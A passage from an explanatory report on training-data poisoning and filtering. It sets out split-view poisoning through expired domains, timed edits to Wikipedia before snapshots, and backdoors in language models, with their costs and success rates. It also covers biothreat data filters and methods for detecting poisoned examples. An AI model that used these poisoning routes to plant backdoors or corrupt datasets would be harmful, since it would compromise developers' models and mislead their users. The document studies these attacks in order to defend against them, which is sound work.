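A very low prior is also hard to support with past error rates. If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen records and finds no bad ones, the true share of bad records could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, at 95% confidence. Supporting a prior of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks with no bad records found, and the reviewer might not recognise poison. A developer who assigns such a low prior relies mostly on beliefs about who can write to the source and who checks it, and these beliefs can be wrong.

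### When a web address changes owner

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each image. The maintainers often can't distribute the images because of copyright, privacy or storage costs, so each user downloads them from the original sites. By then, an address may belong to someone else. Domain names are rented, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and choose what it serves.

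Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the user sees different content from the maintainer. They measured the exposure of ten datasets by looking up every domain from two places in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale. The table shows seven of the datasets, and its last column multiplies the share for sale by the dataset's size.

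| Dataset | Released | Data on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 (at least) | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | About 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | About 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | About 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | About 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | About 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | About 747,000 |
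| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | About 232,000 |

Spending $1,000 on expired domains gives an attacker a larger share of an older dataset, because more of its domains have expired, but far more images in a large recent one. Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison, which is true when measured by share. If harm depends on the number of poisoned examples, as it did for backdoors in language models, the newer datasets are more exposed. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of any of the datasets, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

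The researchers tested how many images would do damage by training an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In another test, a safety filter wrongly flagged a chosen picture as indecent in more than 90% of trials. An attacker can't change the captions in the list and so can use only images that already have suitable captions, but the researchers found enough of these for a budget of $1,000.

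To check whether anyone still downloads these datasets, they also bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests, without serving any images. Even under strict criteria for identifying dataset downloads, they found more than 800 that an attacker could have poisoned. New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, domains costing less than $1,000 in total already held 0.1% of its images.

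The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains with both a new owner and new images, and found only a domain trader who served advertisements. The search covered only those two datasets and ended in 2022. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, still describes expired domains as a way into training data and calls attacks on web-scale datasets "increasingly practical".

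### When someone edits a reference site before a snapshot

An encyclopedia with active editors is usually safer than the open web. Wikipedia's volunteers, for example, undo much of the vandalism within minutes. But developers train on downloaded snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month. A snapshot keeps any bad edit that was present when it was taken, even if an editor corrects the live article a minute later.

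Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot program processed articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. They could usually predict within about half an hour when it would reach an article. About a third of reversions took longer than an hour. They used these figures to calculate the 6.5% estimate for English Wikipedia that Zhang and colleagues later relied on. They worked only from edit histories and did not change the site. They note that Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%.

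Of the 35 non-English Wikipedia editions that the team examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Snapshots of small editions take less time and vary less, which makes their timing easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so a developer who gives every edition the same high trust grade applies the most lenient filtering where poisoning could do more harm.

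### Defences and what they break

The maintainer can guard against a change of owner by publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and even a tiny change to the file changes the code. The user recalculates the hash after downloading and discards any file that doesn't match.

This defence loses data because honest websites also resize, crop and compress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of CC-3M with a 2023 download. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images that were still available, apparently almost all of them for harmless changes. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to match a given hash.

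Hashes also help only if the user checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added image hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most widely used download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

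Storing the files avoids the problem of changing links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), an image dataset, archives its images instead of linking to other websites. It cites a Pew Research finding that about 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, so archiving also keeps a dataset from shrinking. But someone has to pay for the storage and have the right to share the files, so the dataset includes only freely usable images.

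Defences for reference sites require an attacker's edit to survive longer in order to be copied. Wikipedia, for example, could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an edit made at a random time would have about a 10% chance (2.5 / 24) of being in place when its article was copied. This assumes the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

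Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The snapshot would be a day older and would leave out ordinary users' improvements from that day, because the method accepts late changes only from trusted moderators. Otherwise, an attacker could use the waiting period to make more edits.

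Neither method stops an edit that looks correct to the moderators, and both work less well on articles that few people watch. The open web has no trusted original to compare with and no editor to wait for. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim or a captioned image only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This rule would also remove accurate information that only one site publishes, which includes most original reporting and much local knowledge.

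### Signatures and provenance records

In May 2025, security agencies turned several of these defences into official advice. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cyber defence agency), the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK, covers data from collection to use. It advises organisations to

- use authoritative sources as far as possible and record where each piece of data came from
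- check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and sign it on arrival
- have each person who changes the data sign the new version
- keep the history in a signed log that allows additions but no alterations
- check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop and audit the data if the check fails
- ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material.

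A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Signing billions of records separately would be cumbersome, so a developer can sign one value that covers them all. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes this for a set of sound recordings. A program calculates a hash for each record from its identifier, label and files. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, called the root, is left. Changing a single label changes the root and invalidates the signature. To confirm that one record belongs to the signed set, a checker needs about 20 hashes for a million records and 30 for a billion.

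Provenance is the record of where data came from and what was done to it, and it can extend to the finished model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a signed record that lists the versions and hashes of the datasets, how the developer sampled them, and the training code and settings. It also includes the hash of the model file, so nobody can attach the record to a different model. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can look up which models were trained on it and which data records to remove before retraining.

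A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but it doesn't show that the content is true. If a developer downloads the bicycle article with a planted comment underneath and signs the page, the signature will protect the comment as well as the article. The NSA guidance makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed information about a media file's origin and edits. The suppliers' certificates cover only known problems, so a supplier can honestly certify data that contains undiscovered poison.

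The main objection to the guidance is that nobody can verify web-scale data. At one minute per page, reading the 3.15 billion web documents in the final *Olmo 3* mix would take about 26,000 working years. The data's origins are also hard to trace. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the provenance of pretraining data "complex, layered, and opaque", since developers combine web crawls, books and code from many collections assembled by others. A developer usually signs data only once it arrives, by which time a stranger could already have altered the web page.

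The agencies largely concede this. They ask for checks "as much as possible", call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and don't prescribe exact methods. For web crawls, they recommend relying on agreement between many sites, and they advise organisations that can't afford proper checks not to use crawled data until better trust infrastructure exists. That advice is realistic for a hospital or a bank training a small model on its own records, but it would rule out most current language model training by anyone without a large budget.

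The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. This recommendation looks weaker now than it did in May 2025, because outnumbering the poisoned examples did not stop the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested later that year.

### Small languages and little-known publishers

A developer's lack of information about a site is not evidence that the site is bad, and the site's popularity, measured by links, is a weak guide to its quality. Ostendorff tested harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to a host. In a simulation that collected 10% of the available pages, choosing the best-connected hosts first gave between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as choosing at random. Perfect knowledge of each host's quality would have given 4 to 8 times as many. Choosing by links also reduced the number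 of top-level domains, the endings such as .uk or .fr, from 422 to 223.

Many good pages are on sites that crawlers rarely visit. Ostendorff estimates that one Common Crawl batch from early 2024 left out 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses were already known, assuming the unvisited pages on each host are as good as the visited ones. About 62% of the missing pages were on 6.5% of the hosts, and a disproportionate share were from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories.

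Sampling a site's pages is a better guide to its quality than popularity, but the classifier that scores the sample can be biased by language. The widely used DCLM quality classifier, which was trained on English text, gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts only 0.0005. Nemotron-CC's classifier scored English hosts higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English hosts. A developer who used either classifier to grade sites would be grading them partly on language.

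Blocklists carry similar risks. Wang and colleagues describe one list of 13 million unsafe domains and another of 4.6 million addresses linked to spam and adult content, and caution that such lists may exclude a large amount of data by mistake. Entries can also go out of date. A change of ownership can make a trusted address dangerous, but it can also put an ordinary small business at a blocked address, where it will stay blocked unless someone reviews the list.

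Developers who distrust some sources may also filter out whole subjects. To keep Russian state propaganda out of a multilingual language model's training data, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) blocked websites known for spreading it. It then sorted the Russian text into 200 topics and removed those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. This probably caught propaganda that had spread to sites not on the blocklist, but it must also have removed ordinary history writing and Russian speakers' accounts of their own lives, whoever published them.

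The strictness rule can account for this loss by giving a false positive more weight for some records than for others. Elkan gives the example of card payments, where the cost of approving a fraudulent one depends on its size. Similarly, a good page in a language with little text online is worth more to a model than another English page. If losing it does 10 times as much harm, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 1% to 10 / (10 + 99), or 9.2%, so the forum record with a 9.1% chance of being bad would stay in.

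Raising the threshold also lets in more poisoned text, and a language can have both little text and weak protection, as Wikipedia's smaller editions show. Quarantining flagged text suits these cases better than automatically removing or accepting it, because there may be little enough of it for someone who reads the language to check. For the wider web, Ostendorff suggests reserving part of the crawl for sites the classifier would not choose and monitoring how well the collection covers different languages, but has not tested this.

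## Removing unwanted content from a training set

A source's grade determines how much evidence a filter needs before it removes a record. For unwanted content, the evidence has to come from the text itself, so the developer needs a filter that can recognise what a text is about.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter from start to finish. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted language models that lack knowledge useful for making biological weapons but know as much as usual about other subjects. They built the filter in stages, then trained models with and without it.

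### Writing the policy and labelling examples

The developer first writes a policy describing what the filter should remove. The line is hard to draw in biology because much of the research that could help someone make a weapon also helps others make vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues avoided drawing this line by aiming to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons research but harmless in itself. This made it safe to publish most of the method, but the experiment can't show whether a developer could define dangerous material as clearly.

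A policy also needs a rule for borderline cases. The team used a language model to label some web pages and told it to mark borderline text as unwanted, which favours recall over precision from the start.

The filter then needs labelled examples. The WMDP-Bio project had collected 24,453 papers containing the target knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. Nearly all of this material was scientific writing, while a web crawl also contains lectures, news stories and exam questions. The filter's developers therefore used one language model to rewrite papers in those forms and another to label about 75,000 web pages. The classifier's training set had 198,184 documents, about a third of them unwanted.

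Anthropic had no labelled documents when it built a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, explain that they asked language models to write both the harmful and the harmless examples. They used these to compare classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

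F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, did best, scoring 0.96 with written instructions and no extra training. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the team tried using it to double-check the small model's results. A language model trained on data filtered this way did slightly *better* on the harmful test than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic examples. A developer should therefore test a filter on documents from the dataset it will filter.

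### A cheap first pass

Running a classifier on every document takes a lot of computing power, so O'Brien and colleagues began with a blocklist. A language model extracted scientific terms from 15,231 of the unwanted papers and then reviewed its own list. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in unwanted ones, which left 6,178 terms.

The filter flagged a document if it contained two or more words from its list. Looking up words is very fast, and 91.58% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks.

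The first pass needs high recall because the classifier never sees the documents that the blocklist lets through. The recall of the whole filter is

blocklist recall × classifier recall on flagged documents

so a blocklist with 98% recall followed by a classifier with 90% recall would catch about 88% of the unwanted documents. In tests, the blocklist's recall was 98%, but its precision was only 44% when the test set included web pages.

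*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes an alternative to filtering, cites these figures as evidence that accurate labels are hard to get at scale. The criticism is fair, but O'Brien and colleagues measured the 44% precision on test documents and did not measure precision on the training data. More than a third of the test documents were unwanted, which raises precision, but the blocklist had already flagged the web pages in the test set, which lowers it.

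### The classifier and its threshold

In the two-stage version of the filter, a classifier with a few hundred million parameters scores the flagged documents. It processes long documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

The team set the threshold at 0.0105, which removed 4.96% of the documents in one part of the training data. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%. If the scores were well calibrated, 0.0105 would be the right threshold under the strictness rule when missing a bad document does about 94 times as much harm as losing a good one. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and did little tuning. They didn't derive the threshold by comparing these two harms.

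To choose a threshold, Chen and colleagues trained models on data filtered at several thresholds and compared each model's score on harmful questions with its scores on useful tasks. They settled on 0.939. Scores from different classifiers aren't on the same scale, so this figure doesn't show that Anthropic's filter was more lenient.

Applying both stages of O'Brien's filter to all the data took only 0.83% as much compute as training the model. About two thirds of this was used to generate and label examples with language models. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took about 0.25% as much compute as training. Without the blocklist, the classifier would have had to process every document, which would have raised that figure to about 3% if flagged documents are of average length.

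### Training with and without the filter

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion formed an annealing stage, a short final part of pretraining with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions.

The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and removed every flagged document from both stages. The "weak" filter did the same for the web pages, but in the annealing stage it also used the classifier, which kept about half of the flagged documents. The team replaced the removed text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

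A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question, so the team dropped those and kept 868. They also ran a completion test, in which the model rates each possible answer separately and can't compare them. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

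| Filter | Removed from web pages | Removed from annealing data | Multiple-choice score | Completion score | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filters reduced the completion score to about the level of guessing. The multiple-choice scores fell less, and the model with the weak filter scored slightly lower than the one with the strong filter. That difference is probably noise, since a score on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The weak filter's higher general average is also poor evidence that filtering improves a model, because nearly all of the rise came from one reading test.

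The filtered models might have scored badly because the filter removed most of their practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both gained about 2 points, so missing knowledge probably explains the gap between them.

### Resistance to further training

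Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model to undo its safety training, usually within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues expected filtering the training data to be harder to undo, because fine-tuning would have to teach the model the missing knowledge from scratch.

The team fine-tuned its models on the papers containing the target knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models' scores.

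The team acknowledges that 10,000 steps is a small number in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think obtaining the right documents would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This protection is weaker against a well-funded group with its own experts.

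A later experiment found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the lost ability. For the largest model, removing whole documents gave only 1.5 times as much resistance as RMU, a method for making a trained model unlearn a subject, while removing individual tokens gave 13 times as much. This doesn't contradict the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, because the experiments used different subjects, models and measures, but it suggests that document filters may not always match that advantage.

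### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked filtered models to answer them with and without the relevant summary. The models did well when they had the summary, so a model with a search tool could make up for much of what the filter had removed.

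Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the summaries, and it worked alongside filtering. But no combination of defences held when someone fine-tuned the models and then supplied the summary with the questions. The team points out that someone with a search tool could find the same text without the model, which limits how much extra help the model gives in such cases. This is less reassuring if the person can find the text but needs a model to explain it.

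A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use this limitation by training the model without the sensitive knowledge and connecting it to a restricted library only for trusted users.

### Results from other developers

At the chosen threshold, Anthropic's filter lowered the score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. By the same calculation, O'Brien's strong and weak filters removed 42% and 50% of the advantage on the multiple-choice test. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* calls the two teams' results similar, and filtering did lower scores in both cases. But Anthropic's model, which the team describes only as medium-sized, knew little about the subject even without filtering, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that start with expert knowledge.

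Anthropic found no significant loss on tests of prose, code or general knowledge at that threshold. With stricter filtering, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology, which are closest to the removed subjects. Results in mathematics were too noisy to show a clear pattern.

Rathi and Radford provide some evidence that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They calculated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. To match their largest filtered model, it would need about one thirtieth of that model's compute with document filtering and less than 1/7,000 with token removal. Both gaps were smaller for smaller models. They caution that the trend could reverse if more capable models can learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, and their largest model is far too small to rule this out.

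Companies already filter the training data for their products but publish few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) cites the model card for OpenAI's open-weight model, which describes filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several developers' statements and found that none explained precisely what the developer had filtered, how much, or how it had checked the result.

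The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more basic filter. The developer removed duplicates and sexual content, and took sensitive personal details out of all the pretraining data. It plans to add detection for specific harms later. It also did a separate round of post-training for safety. The public evidence that filtering removes dangerous knowledge therefore comes mainly from research models, and outsiders can't tell how well the filters in commercial products work.

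### What filters remove by mistake

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, shows how much good text a simple blocklist can remove. Google researchers built it from Common Crawl's April 2019 data and discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. A single swear word in the comments would remove an entire article on bicycle repair.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the dataset without the blocklist to see what it had removed.

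| | Documents | Tokens | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | About 500 |
| With the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion | About 430 |
| Removed | 30 million | 42 billion | About 1,400 |

The blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text. On average, the removed documents were more than three times as long as the rest, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. The share of documents removed can therefore greatly understate how much text a filter discards.

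Dodge and colleagues also found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. A word list doesn't distinguish between a word used as an insult and the same word used in discussion or self-description, so it can remove pages by and about these groups that are neither abusive nor sexual. A model trained on the filtered data then has fewer examples of how these people write and what they write about.

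Removing content can do more damage in languages with little text to begin with. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that the multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese.

More careful filters make mistakes too. When O'Brien and colleagues looked at a small sample of what their weak filter had removed, they found a report on oil prices, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. Many of the wrongly removed documents were non-technical pages about the Covid-19 pandemic. The filter also removed translation exercises, perhaps because the classifier had been trained only on English. These mistakes had little effect on the general test scores, but the tests wouldn't detect the loss of a dialect or a community's history.

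Reading documents in chunks also makes a filter more likely to wrongly remove long documents. If one flagged chunk is enough to remove a document, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks independently, the filter will remove about 10% of harmless documents that are ten chunks long (1 − 0.99^10). A developer can reduce this by requiring more evidence before removing longer documents.

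To find out whether a filter wrongly removes some kinds of text more than others, developers can calculate its false positive rate separately for each dialect, language and type of source, and have people check samples of the removed text. Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting what a filter removes as well as what it keeps.

### Whether a model needs bad examples

Some researchers argue that removing too much bad text makes a model harder to control. On this view, a model has to learn what abuse looks like before later training can reliably teach it to avoid abuse.

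*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested this by adding text from 4chan, a web forum known for abusive posts, to the pretraining data of small models. The table shows two measures of toxic output, where lower is better. Steering means adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes.

| Training data and later treatment | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 |
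| 10% toxic data, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| 10% toxic data, instructions in the prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 |
| 10% toxic data, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 |

The toxic data made the untreated model worse, but it also made both treatments work better than they did on a model trained on clean data. When the share of toxic data rose above 10%, the toxicity that remained after steering began to rise again. The best share could easily differ for a larger model or another kind of text.

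O'Brien and colleagues tested an existing pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was easier to mislead with prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

Filtering seems to work differently for knowledge and for behaviour. A model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, and relatively few documents contain them, so removing those documents removes the ability. But it needs only a style of response to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it can piece that style together from ordinary text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

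Even when developers remove dangerous knowledge from the training set, they may want the model to recognise dangerous questions and refuse to answer them. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models can learn this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

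Rathi and Radford think that the token-filtered model learned to refuse when it met unfamiliar words. This would be enough for a single forbidden subject, but it would work less well if a developer removed several subjects and wanted a different response to each. The filtered models did struggle to tell neurology from infectious disease.

The evidence supports removing documents that teach dangerous facts while keeping some examples of bad behaviour that later training can work against. Developers need examples of dangerous text to train their filters, but they can store these separately from the language model's training data.

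### Deleting, masking, relabelling and down-weighting

Deletion is only one way to deal with a bad record. Training tries to reduce a weighted total of the model's errors:

total error = *w*₁ × *e*₁ + *w*₂ × *e*₂ + …

Here *e*₁ is the model's error on the first record and *w*₁ is the weight the developer gives that record. Deleting a record sets its weight to zero. Down-weighting uses a weight between zero and one, so the record has less influence. Masking sets the weight to zero for only part of a record. Relabelling keeps the weight but changes the answer the model should learn.

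**Deletion** is the best choice when most of a record is bad or when keeping any copy does harm, as with illegal images, which people sometimes find only after a dataset's release. Deletion is also simple and leaves nothing for later training to bring out.

**Masking** is better when the unwanted part is short and the rest is worth keeping. A developer can replace a bank account number with a placeholder and keep the rest of the letter, as Beam's developer did with personal details. Masking can also remove short passages from documents that look harmless as a whole. Such passages can affect what a model learns. Radford and others found in 2019 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French from brief quotations in English web pages.

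Rathi and Radford compared two ways of masking medical tokens. "Loss masking" lets the model read the tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. "Removal" also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. To compare token filtering with document filtering, they filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained a model for each setting. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the model's grasp of biology than document filtering did.

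Individual tokens are hard to label because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford used an existing tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token, and it reached an F1 score of 0.89.

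When the researchers flipped labels at random, even a small increase in label errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold made up for some of the classifier's mistakes but also removed useful text. Labels for whole sentences or documents worked nearly as well as token labels for training the classifier, so a developer without the specialised tool could still use the method.

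**Relabelling** is better than deletion when a record is useful but its label is wrong. If a subscriber reports a genuine invoice as spam, deleting the report keeps the mislabelled example out of the training set, but correcting the label also gives the spam filter an example of mail it should deliver.

Pretraining text usually has no label to correct, but a developer can tag passages as toxic or low-quality and later ask the model for untagged text. This method, called conditional training, suits behaviour that the model should be able to recognise. Chen and colleagues advise against relying on it for weapons knowledge, because the model still learns the facts and a cleverly worded prompt may bring them out.

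Replacing the facts in dangerous text with false information doesn't seem to be a good substitute for deleting the text. O'Brien and colleagues added rewritten papers to the annealing data and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. On some tests, the false papers raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

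**Down-weighting** suits text that is useful in moderation, such as repetitive product pages or rude forum discussions. The 4chan experiment supports this indirectly, because it changed the amount of toxic text rather than its weight. Down-weighting is a poor choice for private details, because the model may still memorise them. It is also risky for dangerous facts, because nobody knows how low the weight must be to stop the model learning them.

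Developers can also let the model learn the unwanted knowledge in a separate group of parameters, then delete those parameters after training. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, this can still work when only half of the harmful examples are labelled, because related knowledge from the unlabelled ones tends to collect in the same parameters. The method could be useful where accurate labels are scarce, and the developer could keep the complete model for trusted users. However, if the separation is incomplete, some of the knowledge stays in the released model, whereas text deleted before training never reaches it.

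## Detecting poisoned examples before training

A developer looking for poisoned records usually doesn't know what the attacker wants the model to learn, and so can't describe them in a policy as they could describe weapons research. Detection methods are therefore based on the assumption that a record able to change a model must differ measurably from clean records. Some methods compare records with one another, while others train a model with and without a record and compare the results.

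Comparing records by their raw pixels or words works poorly. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers called a representation. These numbers can serve as coordinates that place each record at a point, with records that the network processes similarly close together. Poisoned records should then appear in unusual places. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, where every record has a label. The methods are harder to apply to language models because web text lacks labels.

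### Distance from the class average

The simplest method runs every record through a trained network, averages the representations in each class, and removes records whose representations are too far from their class's average. It doesn't require any records known to be clean, and it takes one pass through the network per record.

Removing the records farthest from the average works less well when more of the data is poisoned, because the poisoned records shift the average toward themselves. Suppose 95 clean records lie at 0 on a line and 5 poisoned ones at 10. The average is 0.5, so the clean records are 0.5 away from it and the poisoned ones 9.5 away. If 40 of the 100 records are poisoned, the average moves to 4 and the distances become 4 and 6, which are much harder to tell apart once the records also vary within each group. The method also removes unusual but good records.

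*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) describes a filter for poisoned examples with correct labels, such as cat pictures altered slightly so that the trained model mistakes one particular dog for a cat. For this attack to work, the network's internal measurements of the altered cats have to resemble those of dogs. The filter uses measurements from several layers to compare each record with the average of every class, and removes any record that is closer to another class's average than to its own.

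In tests on two collections of small images, the method outperformed earlier defences, and the poison it missed had no effect on the model. It needs a pretrained network that the developer can trust, but no clean records. The researchers tested it only for training a new classifier on top of such a network.

### Disagreement with nearest neighbours

A class may contain several distinct groups, such as photographs of cats indoors and outdoors, and its average may not resemble any of them. Another method compares each record only with the *k* records whose representations are closest to its own, and removes it if most of them have a different label. A picture of a car labelled "cat" would probably be closest to other pictures of cars, so the filter would remove it.

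This method also works without known clean records, but searching for neighbours in a large dataset takes time and memory. It fails when poisoned records surround one another. If *k* is 10, seven poisoned records with the same label are enough, because each can have the other six, a majority, among its ten neighbours. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) note in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that stronger attacks place poisoned records close together. The method would also miss poisoned records that are correctly labelled. The spam messages containing "gearbox" in the earlier SpamBayes example really were spam, so their neighbours would agree with their label.

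### High loss

A model's loss on a record measures how badly its prediction fits the record's label. A common formula for classifiers is

loss = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the label. A label with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6. A developer can train a model, rank the records by loss and remove those at the top. This requires one training run and no clean data, and it finds many ordinary labelling mistakes.

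Filtering by loss or model confidence works badly against poisoned examples that fit their labels. Yang and colleagues trained image classifiers on data containing 500 subtly altered pictures, then removed different combinations of them to see which ones the attack needed. When they trained a network from scratch, only 8% of the poisoned pictures mattered. Removing the pictures with the highest loss, or those the model was least confident about, took out mostly clean pictures and left enough of the important poisoned ones for the attack to work.

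Yang and colleagues found a better signal in the gradient, the direction in which a record pushes the model's parameters during training. The poisoned pictures that made the attacks work had gradients unlike those of other pictures in their class, and unlike each other's. Their method repeatedly removes records with such isolated gradients while the model trains. It sharply reduced the success of several attacks, with only a slight loss of accuracy, and ran 6.9 times as fast as the best earlier defence. But it could also remove rare and useful records, which may be isolated for reasons other than poisoning, and average accuracy might fall only slightly as a result.

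### Spectral signatures

Even when no single record stands out, a group of poisoned records can shift the data in a common direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, designed a method to find that direction. The developer

1. trains a network on the suspect data
2. takes the representations of all records with one label and subtracts their average, so that they are centred on zero
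3. finds the direction in which the centred representations vary most
4. scores each record by its squared projection on that direction, which measures how far along it the record lies
5. removes the records with the highest scores, repeats this for every label and trains a new network on what is left.

If *r* is a record's representation, *m* the average for its label and *v* the direction of greatest variance, with length 1, then

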